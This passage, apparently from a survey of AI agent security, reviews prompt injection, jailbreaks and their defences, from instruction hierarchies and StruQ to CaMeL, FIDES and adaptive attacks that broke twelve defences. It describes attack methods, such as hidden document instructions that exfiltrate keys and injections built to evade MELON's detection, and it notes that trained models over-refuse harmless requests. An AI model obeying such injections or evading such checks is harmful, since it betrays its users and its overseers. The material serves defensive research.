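A defender could also paraphrase every prompt before the model receives it. The hidden digits depend on the exact choice of words, so a thorough rewrite should destroy them, though it might also change what an honest user asked for. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that identifies machine-written text. Ball and colleagues prove that if a watermark can survive certain edits, an attack can too, but they acknowledge that nobody can yet make a watermark that provably survives every edit.

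These theorems all concern filters outside the model. The probe that Cunningham and colleagues use takes the model's internal computations as input, so the theorems don't cover it. The model has to decrypt a hidden request before answering it, and a probe might detect the request at that point. Developers have the access needed to build such a probe, but most customers and regulators don't. The 2026 paper recommends giving government auditors this access.

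## Instructions and data in the same channel

The theorems about filters mostly concern text that is harmful whoever wrote it. In a prompt injection, the same words can be a normal request when they come from the user and an attack when they come from a stranger. A defence therefore has to distinguish the user's instructions from the data the user wants the model to work on. David C argues that current language models have no built-in way to do this, and that there is a good chance nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection.

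This argument is based on how models work and is not a proof. It fits the models and training methods researchers have tested well, although newer training has made injections much less successful. Even if a model separated instructions from data perfectly, attackers could still mislead it with false information.

### How databases solved the problem

SQL is the language in which programs send commands to databases. Suppose a shop's website looks up orders by pasting whatever name a visitor types into a command:

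`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE name = 'Smith'`

The quotation marks show the database where the name begins and ends. But a visitor can type a quotation mark too, followed by more SQL. If the visitor types `x' OR 'a' = 'a`, the command becomes

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE name = 'x' OR 'a' = 'a'`

Since "a" always equals "a", the database returns every customer's orders. This is SQL injection. A parameterised query prevents it by sending the command and the name separately:

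`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE name = ?`

The database works out the structure of this command before it fills in the name, so nothing in the name can change the structure. It searches for a customer literally called `x' OR 'a' = 'a` and finds none.

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) traces the same flaw back to early payphones, which sent a tone down the voice line to signal that a caller had hung up. Callers got free calls by playing the tone on a toy whistle from a cereal box. Engineers eventually fixed this by giving the signals their own channel.

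SQL injection was common for years before websites widely adopted the fix, parameterised queries. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* names Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government among the victims in the 2010s. David C fears a similar wave of breaches as companies add language models to most of their software, this time with no equivalent fix.

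A language model receives everything as one sequence, and no earlier step fixes which parts are commands. The model can't summarise a web page in that sequence unless the page affects its output. A boundary inside the model would therefore have to let a document's content influence the answer while stopping commands in the document from influencing it, although both pass through the same computation.

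### The confused deputy

David C suggests thinking of prompt injection as a "confused deputy" problem, in which someone tricks a program into using its authority for them. For example, suppose an office program can write to the company's billing file but the employees who use it can't. An employee could overwrite the file by asking the program to save a report there. The programmer can fix this by making the program check the employee's permissions instead of its own.

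An assistant with access to someone's files is also a deputy. *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs* (Schneier, 2025) discusses a demonstration in which a user asked ChatGPT to summarise a meeting. A shared document contained hidden instructions to search the user's Google Drive for access keys and send them to an outside server. Schneier, a security specialist, concluded that no AI agent was secure against such attacks.

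The office programmer's fix is hard to apply to language models because it depends on knowing who made the request. When a model outputs a command to search the drive, all the text in its input contributes to that command, so the surrounding software can't simply look up whether the user or the document caused it. For this reason, David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to limit what a deceived model can do. If the remaining risk is unacceptable for a product, it may be a poor use for a language model.

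The argument can be set out as four premises:

1. A model can reliably ignore commands in untrusted text only if it has a boundary between instructions and data.
2. Current models have no such boundary.
3. Training can only imitate one.
4. Attackers can fool an imitation.

Few specialists dispute the first two for ordinary models, whose role tags are just more tokens in the sequence. The claims about training are easier to test, because several groups have tried to train models to separate instructions from data.

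### Ranking instructions by source

In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank the system prompt above the user's messages, and both above text from tools. To teach it to follow lower-ranked instructions that were compatible with higher-ranked ones, they split requests such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into pieces, placed the pieces at different ranks, and trained the model to respond as it would to the whole request. They also trained it to answer as if it had never seen the instructions it should ignore.

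Resistance to attacks rose by up to 63%, and by up to 34% for kinds of attack left out of the training. The model also refused more harmless requests that looked like attacks. Wallace and colleagues expected it to remain vulnerable to powerful attacks, and *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reports that recent evaluations still found the ranking brittle in commercial models.

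Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, give the ranking a formal rule. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the responses that satisfy the instructions at rank i, counting down from the top. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if any response satisfies both, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

The model should apply instructions in order of rank, with each one narrowing the set of acceptable responses, and ignore any instruction that would leave none. If the system prompt forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for Spanish, the model should answer in Spanish without revealing the PIN. If a web page then contains an instruction to reveal the PIN, no response can satisfy both that instruction and the system prompt, so the model should ignore the web page's instruction.

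Taken literally, this rule is too weak for prompt injection. A web page that tells an assistant to forward the user's e-mails doesn't contradict a request to summarise the page, because the assistant could do both. The rule blocks the attack only if we read the user's request as forbidding everything the user didn't ask for. Wallace and colleagues avoided this problem by training their model to ignore every instruction it found while browsing, including unrelated ones.

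Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on simple tasks in which a short program could check whether the model had obeyed the higher-ranked instruction. During training, another model repeatedly revised its attacks against the latest version of GPT-5-Mini. After training, GPT-5-Mini's score on a fixed set of OpenAI's prompt injections rose from 44% to 100%. The researchers also paid 127 people to attack the models on the training tasks, offering bonuses for success and letting them keep revising their attacks.

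| System | Tasks on which attackers succeeded | Average attempts per task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 36.2% | 33 |
| After the training | 11.7% | 52 |
| After the training, with a second copy checking the output | 7.1% | 43 |

This is a large improvement for a modest loss of quality in ordinary chat, where the trained model's answers beat those of an older OpenAI model 66% of the time, down from 71%. But persistent people could still attack it successfully, and so could an automated attacker, whose success rate climbed gradually as Guo and colleagues trained it against the finished model.

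### Training models to ignore commands in data

StruQ divides the input more simply, into a prompt that the model should obey and data that it shouldn't. The software marks the start of the data with reserved tokens and deletes any copies of them from the data, so an attacker can't insert a genuine marker. This part works much like a parameterised query. The model then has to learn what the marker means, so Chen, Piet and colleagues trained it on examples in which the data contained extra instructions and the answers ignored them.

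In the tests, hand-written attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time. Attacks optimised by a program succeeded more often. The success rate of one kind, in which another model writes and refines the injection, fell from 97% to 9% on a Llama model. The success rate of a white-box attack that uses gradients fell only from 97% to 58%.

Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, think StruQ fell short because its training only made good answers more likely. A language model can produce so many different answers that raising the probability of a good one hardly lowers the probability of the answer the attacker wants. Their method trains on both. It tries to increase

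log(p(good) / p₀(good)) − log(p(bad) / p₀(bad)),

where p is the probability that the model gives to an answer and p₀ is the probability it gave before this training. "Good" is an answer to the user's instruction, and "bad" is an answer to the planted one. Hand-written attacks then never succeeded in their tests. The table shows the success rate of the strongest optimised attack they tried.

| Defence | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
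|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 97% |
| StruQ | 27% | 45% |
| SecAlign | 1% | 8% |

These tests used one planted instruction, to print a particular word. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) used more varied tasks and planted instructions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gradient attack scored above 0.8 against StruQ on both benchmarks, and 0.72 against SecAlign on one of them.

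SecAlign also had a flaw that is good evidence that training only imitates a boundary. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, applied it to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and found that the share of ordinary agent tasks it completed fell from 59.8% to 6.2%. The training examples had always put the planted instruction at the end of the data, so the model had learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, which in an agent is often the user's request. When asked to read a file and adjust a rent payment, a model trained on such examples returned an empty answer.

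They then put about half of the planted instructions at the beginning, and used the original model's own answers as training examples. The new model completed 84.5% of the agent tasks, more than the undefended model, though that gain seems specific to this Llama model. Injections succeeded 1.9% of the time, down from 14.7%. The model also became better at handling commands as text, succeeding 78.9% of the time when asked to reword a command without carrying it out, up from 19.8%. On a different benchmark, a gradient attack designed against the new model succeeded 47.1% of the time, compared with 0.5% for fixed attacks. The paper acknowledges that prompt injection isn't solved, and work on adaptive attacks supports that.

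### Judging the source by style

If these models are imitating a boundary, they must be using some cue to place it. Ye and colleagues investigated this with probes that estimate which role a model assigns to each token. They trained the probes on identical passages of web text inside different role tags, so the probes could learn only from the tags.

They then took users' messages from 200 real conversations and tagged them as tool output. If the models relied on the tags, the probes should have classified almost all of this text as tool output. Instead, the probes gave it an average probability of 76% to 88% of being the user's, depending on the model. The average probability that it came from a tool never exceeded 20%. The models were inferring the source mostly from the way the text was written, which an attacker controls.

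The degree of this confusion also predicted whether an attack would work. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the planted command stayed the same but the text around it varied. The command succeeded in 2% of the attempts where the model represented it as least like a user's message, and in 70% of those where the model represented it as most like one.

Ye and colleagues conclude that models resist familiar injections by recognising typical attacks, such as requests for passwords, rather than by tracking where text came from. Results for commercial models in the Meta-SecAlign paper fit this explanation. GPT-5 followed 0.2% of injections in a test of agents, but 52.6% in a test that planted unrelated instructions in ordinary text. For Gemini 3 Pro, the figures were 2.3% and 74.6%. The gap may also exist because developers concentrated on dangerous actions and cared less about stray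 instructions that do little damage.

A model that catches attacks by treating every request to upload a file as suspicious will also hesitate when the user makes one. The probe results come from four open-weight models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, so larger models may track sources better. The results are strong evidence that current training produces an imitation of source tracking, but they don't rule out that better training could produce something more reliable.

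### Marking every token

Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, changed the model itself. A model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. Normally, the word "delete" has the same embedding in a user's request as in a stranger's e-mail. ASIDE groups the numbers in each data token's embedding into pairs and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so that (a, b) becomes (−b, a). The software chooses which tokens to rotate based on the input they arrived through, so an attacker can't turn the rotation off through the wording of the text.

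After ordinary training with no examples of attacks, these models were much better at carrying out an instruction only when it appeared as an instruction, and not when it appeared as data. Their scores on this test were 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points higher than those of standard models that had only marker tokens and a written explanation. Averaged over six models, the injection success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another. An earlier design by Wu, Zhang and colleagues, which adds a learned set of numbers to each embedding instead of rotating it, made almost no difference in the same tests.

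ASIDE therefore weakens the claim that language models have no inherent distinction between instructions and data. The claim is true of today's standard designs, but developers can build the distinction in. They can't yet ensure that a model acts on it. In one Llama model with ASIDE, a simple classifier could separate instruction tokens from data tokens with 100% accuracy from the first layer. Yet on the second benchmark, injections still succeeded 41.3% of the time against that model, compared with 43.3% for the standard version. The model had to learn to act on the distinction and did so unreliably, whereas a database is programmed to treat a name as data.

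The experiments used small models, with up to 13 billion parameters, and only single exchanges. Zverev and colleagues left out training against attacks to isolate the effect of the rotation, so combining the rotation with such training might do considerably better.

### What a perfect boundary would leave open

Even a model that never followed an instruction in its data would depend on the surrounding software to label its inputs correctly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that training a model to respect privileged tags gives more influence to any text that carries one. If a user pastes a stranger's e-mail into the chat box, the software will probably label the e-mail as the user's words. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues assume correct labels, and say their method can't protect an agent that has to work out for itself which parts of its input to follow.

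Users also often want an assistant to follow instructions in a document, such as the steps in a manual for installing a program. Wallace and colleagues warn that a model that never followed lower-ranked instructions would be much less useful. But if the user can delegate authority to a document, the boundary between instructions and data no longer determines what the model should do. The model has to judge which of the manual's steps are part of installing the program, and an attacker who can edit the manual can try to mislead it.

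An attacker may not need to give any instructions. In the rent example, the user asks the assistant to read a file of notices from the landlord and adjust the payment to match. An attacker could forge a notice of a £200 rent increase or a new bank account for the landlord. Neither notice contains a command, but the assistant would change the payment because the user told it to act on the file's contents. Even a perfect boundary between instructions and data would let both notices through as data. Similarly, a job applicant can invent ten years of experience instead of hiding an instruction to the recruiter's model.

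Parameterised queries have this limit too. They stop a visitor from rewriting a database command, but not from entering a false address. The shop needs other ways to check that the address is real, and the assistant's user would likewise need other ways to check the information the assistant is given.

A perfect boundary would still be very valuable, because it would limit the attacker to lies relevant to the user's task. The forged notice could redirect the rent, but it couldn't make the assistant search the user's files for passwords. An assistant that only summarised documents could at worst give a false summary, though one that paid bills would still need containment.

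## Security that does not depend on the model's judgement

The strongest argument that prompt injection is manageable assumes that attackers can fool the model. Under the containment standard, ordinary software must ensure that fooling it achieves little. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) write in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that once an agent has processed untrusted text, that text must have no means of triggering a harmful action. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, but they think agents with narrower jobs can.

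Some of these designs provide guarantees that no wording can break. However, the guarantees cover only part of the harm an attacker can do, and the designs stop agents from completing many legitimate tasks. They also do nothing about jailbreaks, which developers have tried to address by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model.

### An assistant that pays bills

Suppose an assistant can search its user's mailbox, send e-mails and make payments. The user writes, "Pay the plumber's bill that came this morning." If only the model's training protects the user, a malicious e-mail in the inbox could lead to any of these outcomes:

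- The assistant makes an extra payment to the attacker because hidden text told it to.
- It searches the mailbox for passwords and e-mails them to the attacker.
- It pays the plumber's bill, but into the attacker's account.
- It pays a forged bill that contains no instructions at all.

In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), Costa, Köpf and colleagues used the AgentDojo benchmark to measure attacks that plant instructions. AgentDojo has 97 user tasks in four simulated settings: office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. Against an unprotected agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded, 48 of them in banking.

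### Giving the assistant less power

The principle of least privilege is to give each part of a system only the permissions it needs. For example, the deployer could limit the assistant's payments to £200 a day, or allow payments only to accounts the user has saved. But any permission the assistant needs is also useful to an attacker. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if an agent can send e-mail at all, a planted instruction can make it send confidential data in a plausible message.

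Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns least privilege into a simple test. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- (A) It processes untrusted input.
- (B) It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- (C) It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three should act only under supervision, such as a person's approval. The bill-paying assistant has all three. The deployer could remove A by letting it process e-mails only from trusted senders, but then it couldn't read a bill from a new plumber. Removing B isn't practical because the assistant needs the bank account, which is a sensitive system. The deployer could instead restrict C by allowing payments and e-mails only to trusted recipients or after the user approves them. Meta presents the rule as a way to avoid the worst consequences, and doesn't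 claim that it prevents lesser ones, such as false information in the assistant's answers.

An agent can also give up a property partway through a session. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that it is enough for the agent to lose the tools an attacker could misuse once it first reads untrusted text, and never get them back. Under this rule, an assistant could pay a bill the user described, but not after opening a stranger's e-mail. The proof covers injections that each trigger one tool call, on a schedule fixed in advance. It doesn't cover a model that inspects a secret before deciding whether to obey, or tools whose replies depend on how the agent calls them.

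Another option is to divide the work between two agents, so that the one reading the mail has no dangerous tools. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) tested this on OpenClaw, an open-source agent. Separation alone improved security by a factor of 323, and making the reading agent report in a fixed format reduced successful attacks to zero. The reading agent's summaries still contained 63.7% of injections, but the format kept the second agent from acting on them. According to the paper, the defence would weaken if an attacker learned to hide working instructions in the permitted fields.

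### Making the plan before opening the mail

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), Willison proposed a stricter separation, in which the model that makes decisions never reads untrusted text. Google DeepMind researchers built on this idea in CaMeL, which they published in 2025. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), Willison welcomed CaMeL as an exception to two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress".

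Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. A privileged model receives only the user's request and writes a short program for carrying it out. For the plumber's bill, the program might be:

```
emails = read_emails(today)
bill = quarantined_model("Find the plumber's account and amount", emails)
send_money(bill.account, bill.amount)
```

Ordinary software, called the interpreter, runs the program. The quarantined model reads the e-mails and fills in the account and the amount, but it has no tools. The privileged model receives only the names of these values. An e-mail containing "send £2,000 to this account" can't add a line to the program, so the extra payment never happens. The program also contains no command to send an e-mail, so the assistant can't forward any passwords.

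This property is control-flow integrity, which means untrusted text can't change which actions the program contains or the rules for choosing between them. It doesn't protect the data the actions use. A planted instruction can still make the quarantined model return the attacker's account number, and the third line will then pay the attacker.

CaMeL therefore attaches a record to every value, showing where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against the deployer's rules. Nikolaou and colleagues give an example of a rule for payments, which in words is:

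always (send_money → neither the recipient nor the amount depends on untrusted data).

This rule stops the attacker from redirecting the payment, but it also stops the genuine one, because the plumber's real account number arrived by e-mail too. The software can block the action or, as TechSpot notes, ask the user to confirm it. *PlanGuard* (2026) acknowledges the same difficulty in a related design. When a user says "Pay the bill in the email", an isolated planner can confirm that the user wanted to make a payment, but it has no independent information about the correct recipient or amount.

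A better program would take the plumber's account from the user's saved payees and only the amount from the e-mail. A rule would permit e-mailed amounts up to a limit. A forged bill could then make the user overpay the real plumber, but it couldn't send money to the thief. This works only for payments to people the user has paid before.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six design patterns, of which CaMeL is an example of the fifth. The table applies each to the bill-paying assistant.

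| Pattern | How the assistant would work | What an attacker could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model turns the user's request into one of a few fixed commands and never sees the results | Nothing by e-mail, but the assistant can't read bills |
| Plan, then execute | The model commits to "read mail, then pay" before reading anything | Change the recipient or amount |
| Map-reduce | A separate model checks each e-mail and can answer only "bill" or "not a bill" | Get a malicious e-mail counted as a bill |
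| Dual LLM | A model without tools extracts the details, and the planning model handles them only by name | Corrupt the details |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program like the one above | Corrupt the details, unless the software also checks where they came from |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's message once the model has turned it into a command | Influence that command, if the user pasted in hostile text |

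The patterns limit an agent most when the right next step depends on what it reads. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think this would seldom matter for an e-mail and calendar assistant, since strangers' messages shouldn't determine what it does. Costa and colleagues sorted the AgentDojo tasks by whether one sequence of actions would work whatever the data contained. Only 5% of the office tasks lacked such a sequence, which supports that view, but 44% of the banking tasks did.

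### Labels that follow the data

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, allows more flexibility by letting the planning model choose one step at a time. The software labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result is untrusted if any part of it is, and only people who may read every part may read the result:

readers(x combined with y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y).

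Suppose only the user may read the bank statement, while the user and the plumber may both read their e-mails to each other. Only the user may then read a reply based on the statement and the e-mails, so the software won't send it to the plumber. The software sends data through a channel only if everyone who can read the channel is permitted to read the data. A separate rule allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the decision to act and the action's details depend on trusted data alone. The deployer can relax this rule for some details, for example by allowing untrusted text in the body of a message but not in the recipient's address.

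FIDES hides untrusted results from the planning model by replacing them with variable names. Sometimes the planning model needs to know what a variable contains, for instance whether a set of e-mails includes an unpaid bill. A quarantined model can then read the e-mails and answer, but the software restricts its answer to "yes" or "no". An attacker may make the answer wrong, but can't fit an instruction into it. The deployer can therefore decide that such an answer is safe enough to act on.

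The table shows the AgentDojo results with GPT-4o. The task completion rates are from tests without attacks.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 152 | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Unprotected design plus the rules | 0 | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| FIDES without the rules | 21 | 64% | 50% | 65% | 64% |
| FIDES with the rules | 0 | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

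The rules stopped every attack, but average task completion fell from 84% for the unprotected agent to 50% for FIDES. That was still eight percentage points higher than for an ordinary agent with the same rules. With a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, the advantage grew to 16 points, and FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Both models are now old, and current ones would probably make fewer mistakes with the variables.

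Better models won't recover all of the loss. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, and the rules correctly prevent an agent from making a payment on the authority of an untrusted file. Costa and colleagues say that most of the failures they inspected were of this kind, with the rules working as intended.

### What the guarantee covers

The zeros in the table mean only that no attack broke the rules. Under AgentDojo's own scoring, three attacks succeeded against FIDES with the rules on. Costa and colleagues excluded them after manual inspection, because such cases involved actions the software had blocked, messages the rules permitted, or changes to text that didn't affect the agent's actions. Excluding them is reasonable in a test of the rules, but a user might well care about altered text.

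The guarantee also depends on correct labels. In their tests, Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. A real deployer has no list of attacks to work from. If the deployer trusts calendar entries and forgets that strangers can send invitations, an attack sent in an invitation can succeed without breaking any rules.

FIDES also assumes that the user's messages, the deployer's instructions and the tool descriptions are trustworthy. It controls only direct flows of data, so some information can leak through the agent's choices. For example, if the agent pays a bill only when the mailbox contains a certain message, the recipient learns from the payment that the message exists. Blocking such leaks would require forbidding almost all outside actions once the agent has read something private.

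Under these assumptions, the guarantee is stronger than a good score for a trained model. The rules don't depend on how an attack is worded, so rewording it doesn't help. The attacker has to find a wrong label, a weak rule or a bug in the software.

### Successors in 2026

CaMeL checks its rules only when the program reaches each tool call. Nikolaou and colleagues built CaMeLoT, which also checks the whole program before it runs. It maps every path the program could take and searches for one that breaks a rule, such as "never pay until the user has approved". If it finds one, it sends the path back to the privileged model, which can rewrite the program. The map treats loops as if they could repeat any number of times, so the check can reject some safe programs.

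*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. These agents normally look at the screen before each step, but CaMeL's planner can't do so because it must not see untrusted content. Instead, the planner wrote a program in advance with a branch for each situation it could predict, such as a pop-up covering the page. The programs averaged 213 lines and 41 tool calls, compared with 52 lines and five tool calls on AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, the protected agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

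An attacker still can't add steps to such a program, but can make it take the wrong branch. In one attack by Foerster and colleagues, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice, and the agent clicked on it because the program included an instruction to dismiss cookie notices. Rules about data are hard to apply here because, while a command to send money has a clear meaning that software can check, a click at certain coordinates might pay a bill or close a window.

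Protection in everyday products is often weaker. The security company Sophos notes that OpenClaw can run its tools in an isolated environment, but only if the user switches this on. Even then, the environment is "not a perfect security boundary", according to OpenClaw's documentation.

### False summaries, tired users and broad authority

An assistant can do harm without taking a forbidden action. If the user asks for a summary of the morning's mail, a malicious e-mail could make the quarantined model leave out an overdue bill or falsely report that the plumber has changed banks. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that an injection could make a summary empty. A deployer could prevent the assistant from passing on any text that depends on untrusted data, but then the assistant couldn't summarise a stranger's e-mail.

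False summaries also weaken the most common fallback, asking the user. If the assistant has just reported that the plumber has a new account, the user is likely to approve a payment to it. A confirmation screen should therefore show the recipient's name from the bank's records, not a description written by the model.

A more basic weakness of approval is that tired or overloaded people will approve unsafe actions, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn. Meta likewise says its rule can fail when users blindly confirm warnings. Someone who has approved 200 genuine payments may not check the account number on the next one. Approval works best if the software rarely asks for it, so designs such as FIDES are useful partly because they can let safe actions through without asking.

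The designs also suit narrow tasks better than broad ones. "Pay the plumber's bill" implies a short list of actions, but "deal with my mail" could require almost any action, depending on what the messages contain. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) argues that CaMeL's fixed plans may prevent agents from completing some tasks in changing environments. A plan can also be too permissive. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a file assistant that commits to using only the commands for finding and moving files. An attacker could still use an injection to make the assistant find private documents and move them to a public drive.

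These designs require an assistant's owner to specify in advance what it may do, but a general-purpose assistant is useful because its owner doesn't have to do that. Companies can reduce the problem by building several narrow assistants instead of one broad one. Meta accepts that some popular uses will remain hard to fit into its rule, such as agents that work in the background with nobody available to approve their actions.

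### Removing knowledge from the model

None of these designs stops a jailbreak, because they treat the user's request as trusted and restrict the model's actions rather than its answers. For jailbreaks, the closest equivalent to least privilege is to train a model that lacks the information needed to answer a harmful request.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested data filtering by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list associated with dangerous biology, about 8% of the documents. A milder version, used for the last part of the training data, passed these documents to a classifier and kept those it labelled harmless. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

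The filtered models did much worse on questions about biological threats, but no worse on unrelated subjects. When they had to judge each possible answer separately, instead of choosing from a list, they did no better than chance. They also showed substantial resistance to retraining, even after O'Brien and colleagues trained them on 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text over 10,000 steps. Other ways of making models resist such retraining usually fail within a few hundred steps.

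This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can retrain. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 training steps isn't many and that training for longer would cost little. They expect the main obstacle to be finding good training material. The questions and documents behind their tests cost over $200,000 to make, and a truly dangerous collection would probably be harder to assemble.

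The filtered models still answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, as can happen when an agent searches the web. Adding a defence that disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous text prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage. An attacker who supplies the passage already has the information, so the model may add little. The tests also used multiple-choice questions and models far weaker than today's best, so they are better evidence about factual knowledge than about the ability to plan and build a weapon.

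### Why hacking skill is harder to remove

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, tried something similar with a much more capable model. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro as an open-weight model in late 2026, it removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes the company's test, in which an agent gets a program's source code, a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, and three attempts to take control of the program. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the scores:

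| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |

The removal raised the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model still achieved about five-sixths of the unfiltered version's improvement over K3. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from training that Moonshot didn't class as security-related, which included general programming tasks it had deliberately kept.

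This isn't a full test of filtering. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of K3, which could already solve a third of the tasks, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the beginning. Moonshot may also have missed some relevant material. Even so, there is a good reason to expect hacking skill to be harder to remove than knowledge about pathogens.

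O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts from a small part of the training data, rather than for general tendencies such as a willingness to comply with harmful requests. In other researchers' experiments, filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to jailbreak. Hacking depends on some precise facts, but also on reading unfamiliar code, predicting what it will do with strange input, and revising a program until it works. Programmers use the same skills to fix bugs, and a model can learn them from ordinary code. A filter strict enough to remove these skills would probably make the model a poor programmer.

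Dual use also makes it hard to decide whether to remove some material, such as detailed reports of software flaws. O'Brien and colleagues avoided this problem by using an existing set of questions to define the knowledge they wanted to remove. A company that sells a programming assistant has to decide for itself what to remove, and its customers include people who defend software. According to Maier, Moonshot argues that open models help such people, for example by checking old code that rarely gets a security review.

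Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid extending what freely available models could do, rather than to make its own model harmless. It reported that DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, so an attacker who found the released Kimi too weak could download V4.1-Flash instead.

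## How defences hold up against attackers who adapt

Containment limits what an attacker gains by fooling a model, while refusal training, classifiers and monitoring have to stop the attacker from fooling it at all. Attacking these three defences shows how well they do that. Attackers who tailor their methods to a defence have broken most of the published defences they have attacked. But a few companies have made their products much harder to jailbreak on certain dangerous subjects, where experts now need hours instead of minutes.

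### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

Researchers usually test a new defence against a fixed list of known attacks, or with a general-purpose attack program not adjusted to it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of 12 recent defences. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and Carlini had worked on a 2018 study that broke most of the image defences it tested.

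Each of the researchers' attackers repeatedly proposed a prompt, observed what the system did, scored the result and revised the prompt. One attacker used gradients. Another was a language model that the researchers trained by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for prompts that came closer to working. A third used an evolutionary search, in which a language model rewrote the most promising prompts. The fourth was a group of more than 500 people in an online competition.

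Two of the defences were mainly meant to stop jailbreaks. RPO adds an optimised instruction to the system prompt, and Circuit Breakers retrains the model on examples of attacks. The reinforcement-learning attacker beat RPO 98% of the time and Circuit Breakers every time.

The other ten were tests of prompt injection. The table covers nine of them.

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of the adaptive attack |
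|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text and tells the model to attend to it | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore commands in data | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Does the same with a later training method | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Check the text with a separate detector | Over 90% |
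| PIGuard | Checks the text with a separate detector | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

The tenth, Data Sentinel, prompts a detector model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the untrusted text, and rejects the text if the model fails. The attack got past this check and made the protected model perform the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

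Most of these defences had attack success rates near zero in their designers' own tests. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against Meta-SecAlign. Attackers can raise these rates by adapting to how a defence works. MELON, for example, runs the model twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a request to summarise what the tools returned. If the model takes the same action in both runs, MELON attributes it to the outside text. An attacker who knows this can evade detection by writing an injection that stays inactive when the model is only summarising.

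People were still the best attackers. On a selected set of scenarios, the evolutionary search succeeded 69% of the time, while the crowd found at least one working attack for every scenario. This comparison favours the crowd a little because it pools the efforts of hundreds of people.

These tests establish whether an attacker can break a defence and, by design, don't measure the resources needed. Nasr and colleagues put no limit on computation, arguing that a defence isn't secure in any deep sense if a cluster of ordinary chips can break it in a day. They also gave the search program the detectors' confidence scores, which an outsider would rarely see. They tested mostly lightweight additions to a model, such as extra instructions and small detectors. None of the 12 defences was a containment design like CaMeL or the full set of classifiers that a leading developer runs on its own product.

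Even so, the results undermine most of the earlier case for relying on StruQ and Meta-SecAlign to stop a determined attacker. More generally, blocking nearly every fixed attack is almost no evidence that a defence will stop attackers who adapt. Nasr and colleagues still think detectors are worth having because they block unsophisticated attacks.

### Prompt injection against deployed agents

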